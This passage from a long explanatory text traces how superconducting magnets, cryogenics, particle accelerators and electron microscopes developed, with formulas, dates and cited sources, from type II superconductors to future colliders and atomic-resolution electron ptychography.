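Some of the delay came from a shortage of liquid helium, which few laboratories could make until Samuel Collins designed a commercial liquefier in the 1940s. But physicists had also been studying the wrong materials. Mercury, lead and tin are now called type I superconductors, which keep a magnetic field out entirely until it reaches a critical value and then stop superconducting. In the 1930s Lev Shubnikov's group in Kharkiv found that some lead alloys let the field in gradually and stayed superconducting in much stronger fields. Stalin's police shot Shubnikov in 1937, and few people followed up the work.

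Alexei Abrikosov explained these type II superconductors in 1957, using an earlier theory by Vitaly Ginzburg and Lev Landau. Their behaviour depends on two lengths. The penetration depth λ is how far a magnetic field reaches into the material, and the coherence length ξ is roughly the shortest distance over which superconductivity can fade out. If λ/ξ is greater than 1/√2, boundaries between normal and superconducting regions lower the total energy. The field then enters as many thin threads, or vortices, each with a normal core and a current circulating around it, while the material between them stays superconducting. Every vortex carries the same magnetic flux, Φ₀ = h/2e, where h is Planck's constant and e is the electron's charge.

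Stronger fields pack the vortices closer together, until superconductivity disappears at the upper critical field:

B_c2 = Φ₀ / 2πξ²

Sanfilippo (2026), in *Superconducting Accelerator Magnets*, gives coherence lengths of 4 to 15 nanometres for low-temperature superconductors. A coherence length of 4 nanometres implies an upper critical field of about 21 tesla, close to the 22 tesla that *New Alloy Shows Promise as High-Field Superconducting Magnet* (Physics Today, 1970) gives for niobium–tin at 4.2 K.

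Besides a high critical field, magnet wire needs a way to keep vortices from moving. An electric current pushes them sideways, and their motion uses up energy, so the resistance returns. Defects about as wide as a vortex core can hold them in place. The best magnet wire is therefore full of carefully chosen defects, whereas Onnes had looked for very pure metals.

Experimenters used such flaws before most of them knew the theory. Symmetry's *Superconducting magnets* describes how G. B. Yntema in 1954 and Stanley Autler in 1959 wound coils from cold-worked niobium, which is full of defects, and produced almost 1 tesla. John Kunzler's group at Bell Telephone Laboratories reached 1.5 tesla with an alloy of molybdenum and rhenium. In January 1961, Kunzler and three colleagues submitted a paper on niobium–tin, which stayed superconducting at 8.8 tesla while carrying more than 100,000 amperes per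 square centimetre. Radio-Electronics (1964) reported a niobium–tin magnet from the electronics company RCA that produced 10.7 tesla, just above Onnes's target.

So the cycle took about half a century, and Abrikosov's theory did more to explain niobium–tin than to lead anyone to it. A 1962 article in Radio-Electronics attributes the Bell result to the company's search for new communications materials, which was an input from outside the cycle.

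### Wire for accelerators and hospitals

Niobium–tin is brittle, which makes it awkward to wind into coils. Niobium–titanium, which researchers identified as a superconductor in 1961, can't withstand as strong a magnetic field but is easy to draw into wire. A usable wire contains many fine filaments of the alloy in copper. Metals at these temperatures have very little heat capacity, so a slight movement of the wire can warm a spot enough to stop it superconducting. The spot then heats further and the fault spreads, which engineers call a quench. The copper gives the current another path. According to Sanfilippo, niobium–titanium magnets typically run at about half of their critical current, with a temperature margin of 1 to 2 K.

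The first big use of this wire was in the Tevatron, an accelerator at Fermilab near Chicago. It started up in 1983 with 990 main superconducting magnets at 4.4 tesla around a 6.3-kilometre ring (Lebrun, 2026, *Cryogenics and the use of superfluid helium in high-energy particle accelerators (1980-2000)*). Manufacturers had to learn to make uniform wire in very large quantities. Makers of magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanners, which need a strong, steady field across a person's body, then used the same kind of wire, and hospitals became its largest market.

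Superconducting magnets were on sale before the Tevatron, which people sometimes credit with creating the industry. In 1971 Hulm, Kasun and Mullan counted about a thousand superconducting magnet systems in laboratories. A researcher could buy a reliable one of 5 to 10 tesla for about 25 cents per gauss, or $25,000 for 10 tesla. The Tevatron's contribution was scale, and Lebrun adds that it trained a generation of specialists. Larbalestier, Fisk and colleagues (1986), in *High-Field Superconductivity*, attribute the spread of these magnets in particle physics, fusion and medical imaging to rapid improvements in composite conductors.

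### Superfluid helium in the Large Hadron Collider

Onnes's notebook for 8 April 1911 also records that as the helium cooled towards 1.8 K, it suddenly stopped boiling and evaporated quietly from its surface. Nobody recognised this second discovery. Below about 2.2 K, liquid helium becomes a superfluid, which flows almost without friction and conducts heat so well that bubbles do not form. Pyotr Kapitza in Moscow and John Allen and Donald Misener in Cambridge discovered this flow in 1938.

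Another half-century passed before engineers used superfluid helium to cool large magnets. In 1984 the planners of CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) wanted 10-tesla magnets, about twice as strong as those in accelerators at the time. Lebrun describes two options, niobium–tin at 4.5 K and ordinary niobium–titanium cooled to between 1.8 and 2 K so that it could carry enough current in so strong a field. CERN chose niobium–titanium, and CERN's *Cryogenics* gives the final design as 8.33 tesla at 1.9 K, with 11,850 amperes in the coils.

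The superfluid also protects the magnets from quenches. It seeps into the windings and can absorb about 2,000 times as much heat per degree of warming as the same volume of superconductor. It conducts heat up to a thousand times better than copper, but not well enough to carry heat along kilometres of magnets. The helium around the coils therefore passes its heat to a pipe running through the magnets, where more superfluid helium evaporates.

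This is a clear return link, because physicists discovered the coolant while studying liquid helium. The helium refrigeration plants relied more on technology developed elsewhere. For example, builders cut costs by adopting screw compressors from ordinary refrigeration, after working out how to remove the oil from the helium.

### Dilution refrigerators

Pumping vapour off liquid helium stops cooling it near 1 K, because hardly any vapour remains. The lighter isotope helium-3 evaporates more easily, but pumping on it reaches only about 0.3 K. Continuous cooling below that relies on a mixture of helium-3 and ordinary helium-4, which separates into two layers below 0.87 K, with nearly pure helium-3 floating on top. The lower layer is mostly helium-4, but about 6.6 per cent of its atoms are helium-3, even as the temperature approaches absolute zero.

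In a dilution refrigerator, helium-3 atoms cross from the upper layer into the lower one and absorb heat, much as molecules do when they evaporate. A pump removes helium-3 from a warmer part of the lower layer, and the machine cools it and returns it to the top. Since the lower layer can always hold some helium-3, the process continues at temperatures where ordinary evaporation has practically stopped. If n moles of helium-3 circulate each second, the cooling power in watts is approximately

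P = 84nT²

A flow of 100 micromoles per second removes 84 microwatts at 0.1 K, but less than one microwatt at 0.01 K.

Heinz London suggested cooling by diluting helium-3 in helium-4 in 1951, and physicists observed mixtures of the two liquids separating into layers in 1956. A group at Leiden built the first working dilution refrigerator in the mid-1960s, about a decade after that observation. Later machines reached a few thousandths of a kelvin. Most helium-3 comes from the decay of tritium made for nuclear weapons, so these refrigerators depend on a supply from outside low-temperature physics.

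### Superconducting sensors

The sharp jump in resistance that surprised Onnes also makes a very good thermometer over a narrow range. A transition-edge sensor is a superconducting film held at a temperature in the middle of the jump, where the heat from a single X-ray photon measurably changes its resistance.

Another sensor, the SQUID (superconducting quantum interference device), measures magnetic fields. Brian Josephson predicted in 1962 that a current could cross a thin insulating barrier between two superconductors without any voltage. A SQUID is a superconducting loop with two such barriers. The largest current it can carry without resistance rises and falls once each time the magnetic flux through the loop changes by one flux quantum, Φ₀, and electronics can detect a tiny fraction of that cycle. A group at Ford's research laboratory built the first SQUID in 1964. SQUIDs now benefit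 low-temperature physics by reading out transition-edge sensors and some thermometers inside dilution refrigerators, but most of their benefit has gone to other fields, such as astronomy and medicine.

Physicists also use superconducting cavities to search for axions, hypothetical dark-matter particles that should occasionally turn into microwaves in a strong magnetic field. Keeping the cavity superconducting in that field is difficult. *Nb3Sn Thin Films Using a Cu-Sn Route for Dark Matter Detection* (2026) describes a South Korean cavity lined with the high-temperature superconductor REBCO. Its quality factor, a measure of how long microwaves persist inside it, was 300,000 at 9 tesla.

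### High-temperature conductors and the latest magnets

In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller at IBM's laboratory near Zurich discovered superconductivity in a copper oxide at around 30 K. Within a year other groups had found related materials that superconduct above 77 K, the boiling point of nitrogen. One such family is rare-earth barium copper oxide, or REBCO. Cooling with nitrogen would save a great deal of power, but heat shakes vortices loose in these materials, so most high-field magnets made with them still run near the temperature of liquid helium. REBCO is attractive for these magnets because it can withstand more than 100 tesla at that temperature.

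The strongest steady fields still come from magnets with copper coils, alone or inside a superconducting coil, which draw tens of megawatts. All-superconducting magnets are catching up:

| Type of magnet | Field | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid of copper and superconducting coils, Hefei | 45.22 tesla | August 2022 |
| Water-cooled copper, Hefei | 42.02 tesla | September 2024 |
| All-superconducting, Hefei | 35.1 tesla | September 2025 |
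| All-superconducting, open to outside users, Beijing | 35.6 tesla | January 2026 |
| High-temperature superconductor without liquid helium | 26.7 tesla | June 2026 |

The figures for magnets with copper coils are from 王 (2026), *冲击更高强磁场 为科学研究“加速*. The Beijing magnet has a usable opening of 35 millimetres, according to *SECUF Achieves Major Breakthrough in All-superconducting Magnet* (Institute of Physics, CAS, 2026). The previous record for a magnet of its kind was 32 tesla, at the US National High Magnetic Field Laboratory.

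Researchers often use older superconductors to build and test magnets made from newer ones. The 35.1-tesla magnet nests high-temperature coils with low-temperature ones, according to TechNode's *China's all-superconducting magnet reaches field 700,000 times stronger than Earth's* (2025). For a planned 40-tesla magnet, the US laboratory tested a REBCO coil inside the superconducting outer coils of an existing hybrid, which supplied 11.4 tesla. National MagLab's *Successful Test of Key Superconducting Coil for Future 40-Tesla Magnet* (2025) reports that the new coil added 5 tesla and survived seven deliberate quenches. The feedback is more direct at the Chinese fusion company Energy Singularity, which built the 26.7-tesla magnet and will first use it to test high-temperature superconductors that the company develops, according to 快科技's *全球首例！能量奇点成功研制26.7T无液氦高温超导绝缘磁体* (2026).

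Most of the money comes from outside. *The 2025 Roadmaps for the US Magnet Development Program* (2025) attributes "extraordinary investments" in REBCO conductors to companies and laboratories that want compact fusion reactors.

Accelerator magnets made with REBCO are less advanced. In December 2026 Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory announced the first REBCO dipole, the type of magnet that steers a beam, to reach 6 tesla, which is still below the field of the niobium–titanium dipoles in the LHC. Heat spreads so slowly through REBCO that a quench can destroy the wire before ordinary sensors detect it. Котов (2026), in *В Беркли испытали сверхпроводящий магнит для ускорителя с полем в 6 тесла*, describes the team's solution, an optical-fibre sensor adapted from equipment for monitoring geological structures. The team's next target is 8 to 10 tesla. At the 15 to 20 tesla that designers want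 for future colliders, magnetic forces would squeeze the conductor much harder, and *Critical transverse compressive stresses of straight and bent CORC® wires* (2026) leaves open whether the type of REBCO wire in the Berkeley magnet could withstand that pressure.

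## Particle accelerators

A particle accelerator speeds up charged particles with electric fields and usually steers them with magnets. Physicists fire the resulting beam at a target or another beam and study the particles that the collisions produce. They also learn how beams behave. Knowledge of beams has improved accelerators many times, but the new particles seldom have, with the antiproton as the main exception.

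Physicists measure particle energies in electronvolts (eV). One electronvolt is the energy an electron gains when it is accelerated through one volt. An MeV is a million electronvolts, a GeV is a billion, and a TeV is a trillion.

### The cyclotron

In the 1920s physicists who wanted fast particles needed very high voltages, which tended to produce sparks. Ernest Lawrence of the University of California, Berkeley, found a way to use a modest voltage many times over. In his cyclotron, ions circle between the poles of a magnet, inside two hollow electrodes with a gap between them. The voltage across the gap reverses every half-turn, so it always pushes the ions forward, and they spiral outwards as they speed up.

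A particle of charge q and mass m in a magnetic field B completes this many turns per second:

f = qB / 2πm

The frequency does not depend on speed, because a faster particle travels a proportionally larger circle. One fixed frequency therefore works from the centre to the edge. For protons in a field of 1 tesla, it is about 15 million cycles a second, which radio equipment of the time could supply. An early cyclotron about 30 cm across had only about 4,000 volts on its electrodes but accelerated protons to 1.22 MeV, an energy given in *Future Colliders for Particle Physics* (2018).

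The formula fails at high speeds. In relativity, m becomes γm, where γ is 1 plus the particle's kinetic energy divided by its rest energy. A proton's rest energy is 938 MeV, so at 20 MeV it circles about 2 per cent more slowly than at the start. It falls further behind the voltage on every turn, until it reaches the gap when the voltage slows it down. Hans Bethe and Morris Rose pointed this out in 1937. A magnet with a stronger field towards the edge would keep the particles in step with the voltage, but a simple magnet of that kind would also let them drift up or down out of the beam.

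### Phase stability

One remedy was to lower the frequency as the particles gained energy. Vladimir Veksler in Moscow (1944) and Edwin McMillan in the United States (1945) independently showed that most of the particles would stay in step, which had seemed unlikely because the particles in a beam never have exactly the same energy.

Suppose the ideal particle crosses the gap while the voltage is falling. A particle with too much energy follows a wider circle, arrives late and gets a smaller push. One with too little energy arrives early and gets a bigger push. These different pushes correct the errors, so every particle's energy oscillates around the ideal value.

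In 1946, about a year after phase stability was proposed, Berkeley started up a large machine based on it and soon accelerated deuterons (heavy hydrogen nuclei) to 190 MeV. Phase stability also made the synchrotron possible. In a synchrotron, the magnetic field rises with the particles' energy and keeps them on a circle of constant size, so the machine needs only a ring of magnets rather than one huge magnet covering the whole area. Both advances came from working out how particles move in an accelerator, not from discovering a new particle.

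### Strong focusing

Particles also stray sideways, and early synchrotrons brought them back with a field that weakened slightly towards the outside of the ring, a method now known as weak focusing. Because the correction was slight, the beam spread widely and needed a wide pipe inside enormous magnets. According to *Collider Experiment*, physicists in the early 1950s expected weak focusing to stop working at around 10 GeV.

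A four-poled magnet, or quadrupole, pushes particles back much harder, in proportion to their distance from the centre. Unfortunately, a quadrupole that focuses the beam horizontally spreads it vertically. The solution is to alternate the two orientations. If two thin lenses have focal lengths f and −f and stand a distance d apart, the focal length F of the pair is given by

1/F = d/f²

A pair of lenses, one focusing and one defocusing, has a net focusing effect whichever comes first, so the pair focuses in both directions. Particles are further from the centre when they pass through the focusing lens, so that lens has the greater effect.

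Ernest Courant, Stanley Livingston and Hartland Snyder published the idea of strong focusing in 1952. It came from work on Brookhaven's Cosmotron, a synchrotron on Long Island, where Livingston had wondered about turning some of the magnets to face the other way. Nicholas Christofilos, an engineer at a lift company in Athens, had applied for a patent on the same principle in 1950, but accelerator physicists overlooked it. The idea therefore arose both from work on an accelerator and from outside the field, but the accelerator physicists were the ones who got it built. Berkeley's weak-focusing Bevatron needed about 10,000 tons of magnet to reach 6 GeV, while Brookhaven's strong-focusing Alternating Gradient Synchrotron reached 33 GeV in 1960 with about 4,000 tons.

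### Colliding beams

When a fast proton hits a stationary one, most of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward. Only the rest can create new particles. For a beam of energy E and a target particle of mass m, the available energy is approximately

E_cm ≈ √(2Emc²)

In a head-on collision between two beams of energy E, it is

E_cm = 2E

*Modern and Future Colliders* (Shiltsev and Zimmermann, 2020) compares a stationary target with colliding beams for protons of 7,000 GeV. The stationary target makes about 120 GeV available, and the colliding beams 14,000 GeV. To get 14,000 GeV from a stationary target, each proton would need about 100 million GeV, some 15,000 times 7,000 GeV.

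The Norwegian engineer Rolf Wideröe filed a patent on colliding beams in 1943, but the first colliders started only in the early 1960s. The difficulty was that a beam is far thinner than a solid target, so most particles miss. The rate of a given reaction is proportional to the luminosity,

L = f N₁N₂ / (4πσₓσᵧ)

where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of particles in two bunches that meet f times a second, and σₓ and σᵧ measure the bunches' width and height. Luminosity has risen by more than six orders of magnitude since the first colliders. Shiltsev and Zimmermann attribute a collider's energy mostly to its magnets and accelerating cavities, and its luminosity mostly to techniques for handling beams. Beam physics therefore accounts for much of the improvement that a chart of energies leaves out.

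### The antiproton as discovery and tool

Antiprotons have the same mass as protons and the opposite charge. A proton that hits another proton can create an antiproton only together with a new proton, which requires a beam energy of at least 5.6 GeV. The Bevatron's designers chose a maximum beam energy slightly above this. In 1955 Emilio Segrè, Owen Chamberlain and their colleagues used the Bevatron to find the antiproton, which most physicists already expected to exist.

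Two decades later, physicists wanted to produce the W and Z bosons, the particles that carry the weak nuclear force. Theory predicted masses of roughly 80 and 90 GeV. CERN's Super Proton Synchrotron could accelerate protons to 450 GeV, but when they hit a stationary target, only about 29 GeV was available to make new particles. In 1976 Carlo Rubbia and two colleagues proposed turning it into a proton-antiproton collider. Because antiprotons have the opposite charge to protons, the same magnets could steer them the other way round the same pipe, so CERN would not need a second ring.

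Antiprotons are hard to collect because a target yields only about one for every million protons that hit it, and they emerge with widely varying speeds and directions. Magnets can make such a beam narrower or more parallel, but not both at once. Simon van der Meer of CERN worked out a way around this limit, called stochastic cooling, which reduces the particles' random motion.

A sensor on one side of a storage ring measures how far the passing particles are, on average, from the centre of the pipe. The signal takes a short cut across the ring to an electrode, which pushes the same particles back towards the centre. A single push would be enough for a lone particle, but in a beam each particle receives a small correct push and a larger random one caused by its neighbours. As long as the particles keep changing neighbours, the random pushes largely cancel over many turns, while the correct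 ones add up. Van der Meer published the idea in 1972, after physicists at another CERN collider detected the faint electrical noise that individual particles make in a beam.

The converted machine began colliding beams in 1981, 26 years after the discovery of the antiproton, and Rubbia's team found the W and Z in 1983. This is an instrument loop in which a discovered particle became a working part of an accelerator, although making it usable took an advance in beam physics. Fermilab's Tevatron also collided protons with antiprotons, from 1987 to 2011. CERN returned to colliding protons with protons for the LHC, which has reached about 3,500 times the luminosity of CERN's earlier proton–antiproton collider. Antiprotons are too scarce to reach that luminosity. CERN still makes them for smaller experiments, including the BASE trap, where they also serve as a vacuum gauge.

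Physicists are unlikely to find a similar use for the Higgs boson, which they discovered at the LHC in 2012. They cannot make a beam of it, because it decays in about 10⁻²² seconds. CERN (2026) describes it as "a radical new tool" for exploring open questions, in the sense that physicists can learn a lot by studying it. Accelerator designers use its mass of 125 GeV to work out what energy a machine needs to produce it in large numbers, but knowing the mass does not help them build that machine.

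### Synchrotron radiation

Charged particles lose energy as light or X-rays when a magnet bends their path. For an electron of energy E, in GeV, and a bending radius ρ, in metres, the loss per turn in MeV is

ΔE = 0.089 E⁴ / ρ

This loss is a severe limit because it grows with the fourth power of the beam energy. CERN's Large Electron–Positron Collider (LEP) ran from 1989 to 2000 in the 27-kilometre tunnel that now houses the LHC. At its top energy of 104.5 GeV per beam, each electron lost about 3.4 GeV every turn. At twice the energy, the loss would have been sixteen times as large. Protons of the same energy lose about a ten-trillionth as much because they are heavier.

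Electron beams lose energy by radiating, but this loss also has the useful effect of narrowing the beam. Each electron loses a little of its sideways motion along with its forward motion, and the accelerating cavities replace only the forward part.

Researchers in other fields wanted the radiation, which is intense enough to reveal the structure of tiny crystals. At first they used X-rays from rings built for particle physics, such as Stanford's SPEAR, and later they got their own rings. These often contain undulators, rows of magnets with alternating poles that make the beam wiggle and emit more light. SLAC's *Nobel Prizes* says that Roger Kornberg did much of his Nobel-winning research on how cells read DNA at Stanford's synchrotron laboratory. According to Brookhaven National Laboratory, two of the three chemists who shared the 2009 Nobel Prize for work on the ribosome, which makes the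 cell's proteins, were long-time users of its light source. Most of the benefit from synchrotron radiation has gone to chemistry and biology rather than back into accelerators.

### Accelerators and Nobel Prizes

Haussecker and Chao (2010), in *Influence of Accelerator Science on Physics Research*, estimated how often accelerators contributed to important physics. They collected 331 documents connected with the Nobel Prizes in Physics from 1939 to 2009. They counted a laureate if one of the laureate's own papers or lectures explicitly cited accelerator physics or equipment as a direct contribution to the work. Thirty-nine of the 141 laureates and 24 of the 85 prize-winning pieces of research met this test, or 28 per cent in each case. On average, accelerators contributed to a prize every 2.9 years.

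Some of Haussecker and Chao's choices are debatable. They left out the theorist Gerardus 't Hooft because experiments at LEP had only confirmed his theory. But their list of laureates, which Rivkin (2018) reproduces in *Nobel Prizes and Accelerators*, includes two groups of theorists because experiments later confirmed their theories. It also includes Ernst Ruska for the electron microscope. Removing these three prizes leaves 21 of 85, or 25 per cent, so the result does not depend much on them.

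The count measures how useful accelerators were to physics, not how often the physics improved accelerators. Only four of the 141 laureates won for accelerators themselves: Lawrence, van der Meer, and John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, who built an early high-voltage machine. Beam physics also helped other instruments, such as Wolfgang Paul's ion trap, which extended the focusing of beams from two dimensions to three.

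Chao had a stake in the answer. In an accompanying letter, he complained that leading journals readily published results from Stanford's new X-ray laser, while a paper reporting the laser's first successful operation was rejected.

### The Livingston plot

In the 1950s Livingston plotted accelerator energies against the years the machines started. The vertical scale is logarithmic, so a straight line means exponential growth. Palmer, in *High Energy Colliders*, finds growth by a factor of about 33 per decade over six decades. Shiltsev and Zimmermann give only a factor of ten per decade for colliders, up to the early 1990s. The figures differ mainly because Palmer plots the beam energy a stationary-target machine would need to match each collider, and that energy rises with the square of the collision energy.

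| Collider | Particles | First collisions for physics | Ring length | Highest collision energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdA, Frascati and Orsay | electrons, positrons | 1964 | 4.1 m | 0.5 GeV |
| ISR, CERN | protons | 1971 | 943 m | 63 GeV |
| Super Proton Synchrotron, CERN | protons, antiprotons | 1981 | 6.9 km | 910 GeV |
| Tevatron, Fermilab | protons, antiprotons | 1987 | 6.3 km | 1,960 GeV |
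| LEP, CERN | electrons, positrons | 1989 | 26.7 km | 209 GeV |
| LHC, CERN | protons | 2009 | 26.7 km | 13,600 GeV |

From the Tevatron to the LHC, collision energy rose about sevenfold in 22 years. Had the earlier trend continued, it would have risen nearly 160-fold.

Accelerator energies kept growing for as long as they did because new techniques kept costs down. In 1954 Enrico Fermi extrapolated from the machines of the time to a ring around the Earth, which *The International Linear Collider* (2007) reports would have cost $170 billion in 1994. *Future Colliders for Particle Physics* estimates that, in 2008 Swiss francs, CERN's Proton Synchrotron of 1959 cost about 60 million per GeV of collision energy and the LHC cost 0.3 million. Part of that 200-fold drop comes from the switch to colliding beams. The total cost still rose about tenfold, to some 4 billion francs for the LHC, because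 energy grew faster than cost per GeV fell.

Governments have not always been willing to pay. The US Congress cancelled the 40-TeV Superconducting Super Collider in 1993, after construction had started. Canelli (2026) reports in *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth* that CERN shed about 800 permanent staff to afford the LHC. Richter (2014) warned in *High Energy Colliding Beams; What Is Their Future?* that without much cheaper technology the field might become too expensive to fund.

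*Prospects for Colliders and Collider Physics to the 1 PeV Energy Scale* adds the more basic qualification that, if the ratio between particle masses is what matters, each tenfold increase in energy opens up about as much to explore as the last. On that view, exponential growth in energy produced only steady progress in physics.

### The next colliders

CERN's preferred successor to the LHC is the Future Circular Collider, a 91-kilometre ring. It would first collide electrons with positrons at up to 365 GeV. The ring has to be long partly to limit the energy lost to synchrotron radiation. Even at that size, each electron would lose roughly 10 GeV per turn at full energy.

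The CERN Council endorsed the plan in May 2026 and aims to decide by 2028 whether to approve construction. Physics Today's *If CERN can come up with the requisite billions* (2026) gives the cost as 15.3 billion Swiss francs, more than a third of it for digging the tunnel. CERN's existing budget could cover about 65 per cent, according to Scientific American. Private donors have pledged $1 billion. WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026) reports that Germany, CERN's largest funder, doubts whether the project is affordable. If it goes ahead, collisions could begin in the second half of the 2040s.

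The same tunnel could later hold a proton collider of around 100 TeV. A ring of that length would reach less than 50 TeV with the LHC's magnets, so the new collider would need magnets with about twice the field.

Plasma acceleration could make machines much shorter. Conventional accelerating cavities reach at most about 100 million volts per metre, so a 1-TeV beam needs at least 10 kilometres of them. In plasma acceleration, a laser pulse or a bunch of particles travels through a plasma, which is a gas of free electrons and ions. The pulse or bunch pushes the electrons aside and leaves behind it a wave whose electric field can be hundreds of times stronger than in a cavity. In 2019 physicists at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory used such a wave to accelerate electrons to almost 8 GeV in 20 centimetres. But a collider would need many such stages in a row, with dense, well-focused beams.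 The CERN Council's *Resolution on the 2026 Update of the European Strategy for Particle Physics* (2026) supports further research but notes that the technology "is not yet proven" for colliders.

Using muons is another way to avoid most synchrotron radiation. Muons are like electrons but 207 times heavier, so at the same energy they radiate nearly two billion times less. At rest they last only about two millionths of a second, much too short for stochastic cooling. Designers plan instead to narrow the beam by sending the muons through material that slows them in every direction, then restoring only their forward motion, much as radiation and cavities together narrow an electron beam.

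The MICE experiment proved the principle of muon cooling, but *Physics Briefing Book* (2025) notes that nobody has tested the full process, which must reduce the muons' spread in energy as well as in position and direction. *A Beamdump Facility at Jefferson Lab* (2025) describes a design with twelve cooling stages of about a hundred units each. In *Input to the SCAC Facilities Subcommittee from the U.S. Muon Collider Collaboration* (2026), American physicists ask government advisers to recognise that the country's plans lack a path to a demonstration machine. *Muon Collider* (2026) estimates that 10 to 15 years of research could lead to a technical design, and to construction by mid-century.

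## Microscopes that pass the diffraction limit

A conventional light microscope cannot show details much smaller than half a wavelength of light, however good its lenses are. This diffraction limit depends on the wavelength and the width of the cone of light that the lens collects. Researchers have got past it by using electron beams, which they focus with magnets much as accelerator physicists do, and by switching fluorescent molecules on and off.

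### Abbe's limit

The German physicist Ernst Abbe derived the limit in 1873. Fine patterns bend light through wide angles. If a pattern repeats at a distance d, the first diffracted beam leaves at an angle whose sine is λ/d, where λ is the wavelength. A lens that misses this beam cannot reproduce the pattern. Lighting the object at a slant lets the lens catch the beam from patterns up to twice as fine, so the smallest spacing it can show is

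d = λ / 2NA

The numerical aperture, NA, equals n sin α, where α is half the angle of the cone of light entering the lens and n is the refractive index of the air, water or oil in front of it. For green light of 550 nanometres (nm) and a good oil-immersion lens with an NA of 1.4, d is 550/2.8, or about 196 nm.

An *E. coli* bacterium is about 1,000 nm long, only five times the diffraction limit, and most proteins measure a few nanometres. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Super-resolved fluorescence microscopy* (2014) suggests this may be why biologists used to think of bacteria as primitive organisms with little inside them. Even the best oils and glasses can't raise NA above about 1.6, so the obvious way to see smaller details was to use something with a shorter wavelength than light.

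### Ruska's electron microscope

In 1928 Ernst Ruska, an engineering student in Berlin, joined a group under Max Knoll that was developing a cathode-ray oscillograph for measurements on high-voltage power lines. The oscillograph is a vacuum tube in which an electron beam traces rapid electrical changes on a screen. Engineers had been concentrating such beams with short coils of wire for around two decades, according to *Life through a Lens* on the Nobel Prize website. In 1927 Hans Busch of Jena calculated that the coil's magnetic field bends the paths of electrons just as a convex glass lens bends light.

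Ruska (1986), in *The Development of the Electron Microscope and of Electron Microscopy*, recalls that Busch's own measurements, by then sixteen years old, fitted the theory badly. This may be why Busch never tried to form an image with a coil. Ruska did so in 1929. In April 1931 he put two coils in a row and magnified a platinum grid about 17 times, roughly as much as a jeweller's loupe. Historians count this apparatus as the first electron microscope.

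Louis de Broglie had proposed in 1924 that a particle with momentum p has a wavelength

λ = h / p

where h is Planck's constant. The Nobel Prize website's page *Ernst Ruska* begins with the discovery of these short electron waves and then moves on to Ruska's microscope, as if one had led to the other. Ruska remembered it differently. He and Knoll were engineers who had not heard of de Broglie's thesis, and they simply hoped that electrons were extremely small. When Ruska learned of it in the summer of 1931, he was disappointed that a wavelength would limit his microscope too. He cheered up after working out how short the wavelength was.

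Ruska was recalling events from 55 years earlier, but Busch's theory supports his account, since it treats electrons as particles on curved paths and does not involve waves. De Broglie's theory did help Ruska and Knoll predict what resolution the microscope could reach. Electrons accelerated through 75,000 volts have a wavelength of about 0.0043 nm. In 1932 they divided this by their lens's half-angle of 0.02 radians, leaving out the factor of 2 for slanted lighting, and forecast a resolution of 0.22 nm. Most experts considered this unrealistic, and it took 40 years to achieve.

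Ruska's next microscope, finished in 1933, magnified 12,000 times and showed finer detail than any light microscope. It also helped with his worst practical problem, the beam burning samples to cinders. He noticed that very thin samples still produced a clear image, because they scattered electrons instead of absorbing them. This also meant they heated up much less.

A Siemens model from 1954 lit only a tiny area, which kept the sample cool, but its images went dark within seconds because traces of hydrocarbon vapour left in the vacuum condensed on the sample. Ruska's team solved this by chilling the sample's surroundings with liquid air, so that the vapour condensed there instead.

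### Why round electron lenses blur

A round electron lens bends the outer rays too strongly, so they come to a focus before the inner ones. The resulting blur, called spherical aberration, grows with the cube of the lens's half-angle. Microscopists could reduce it by narrowing the beam, but this made diffraction worse. The best compromise gives a resolution of about

d = 0.66 C^(1/4) λ^(3/4)

where C measures the lens's spherical aberration. For a 200,000-volt microscope, λ is 0.0025 nm, and a typical C of 1.2 millimetres gives d = 0.24 nm, or nearly a hundred wavelengths.

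Makers of glass lenses cancel this blur by adding a lens with the opposite fault. In 1936 Otto Scherzer proved that no round electron lens could have that opposite fault. Rose explains in *Correction of Aberrations* that the formula for C adds up squared terms, so C can never be negative. Raising the voltage would shorten the wavelength, but according to the Microscopy Society of America, Scherzer realised that it would also damage samples, especially those made of light elements.

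Scherzer's proof assumed a round lens, a steady field and no electric charge in the beam's path. In 1947 he pointed out that dropping any one of these assumptions would make correction possible, and he designed a corrector from electrostatic lenses that were not round. Harald Rose, who later helped build a successful corrector, describes fifty years of attempts in *The Long-Lasting Struggle to Achieve Atomic-Resolution Microscopy*. In 1956 Gottfried Möllenstedt deliberately made the aberration much worse, then used Scherzer's corrector to sharpen the image about sevenfold. This showed that the principle worked, but no corrector improved on the best uncorrected microscopes. The microscopes were too unstable, and their alignment drifted before anyone could measure and remove the remaining errors. Eventually funding agencies around the world refused to pay for more attempts.

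Rose, Maximilian Haider and Knut Urban started again with a simpler design and funding from the Volkswagen Foundation. Their corrector used two six-pole magnets, or sextupoles, with round lenses between them. The first sextupole distorts the beam into a triangular shape and pushes the outermost rays outwards, which is the correction the microscope needs. The second removes the triangular distortion but adds to the outward push. In July 1997 the corrector improved a microscope's resolution from 0.24 to about 0.12 nm. The following year, Ondrej Krivanek's group corrected a scanning electron microscope, which moves a fine beam across the sample. An American project reached 0.05 nm in 2009.

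The return link here is a theory of the electron lens, from which designers learned which assumption to break. The cycle took 50 years from Scherzer's 1947 proposal, because the theory was ready long before the equipment. *Emergence of aberration correctors for electron lenses* argues that success almost certainly had to wait for computers, which simulated the beam's path, guided the machining of parts and controlled the lenses. The computers came from outside this cycle.

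### Images without a sharp lens

Electron ptychography relies on computers even more. A detector records the full pattern of scattered electrons at many overlapping beam positions, and software calculates what sample would produce all the patterns. Electrons that scatter through wide angles carry information about fine details. The detector records even those that an ordinary lens would miss, so ptychography gets past the limit set by the lens's aperture (Clark and Nellist, *Electron Ptychography*, 2025).

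According to Physics World's *Electron images achieve record breaking resolution*, a Cornell team led by David Muller reached a resolution of 0.039 nm in 2018 with a detector sensitive enough to record both the intense central beam and the faint scattering around it. In *Atom-by-atom Imaging of Moiré Phasons using Electron Ptychography*, Zhang, Ahammed and colleagues (2025) distinguished atoms that appeared 0.0147 nm apart. The atoms were in two stacked layers of tungsten diselenide, so they looked closer together from above than they really were.

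At this resolution, the atoms' motion blurs the picture. Zhang and colleagues used the blur to measure how much tungsten atoms vibrate at room temperature. The averages ranged from 0.0058 to 0.0068 nm in different parts of the material. PARADIM (2026), a US materials research facility, reports that thermal vibration now limits Muller's images more than the optics do.

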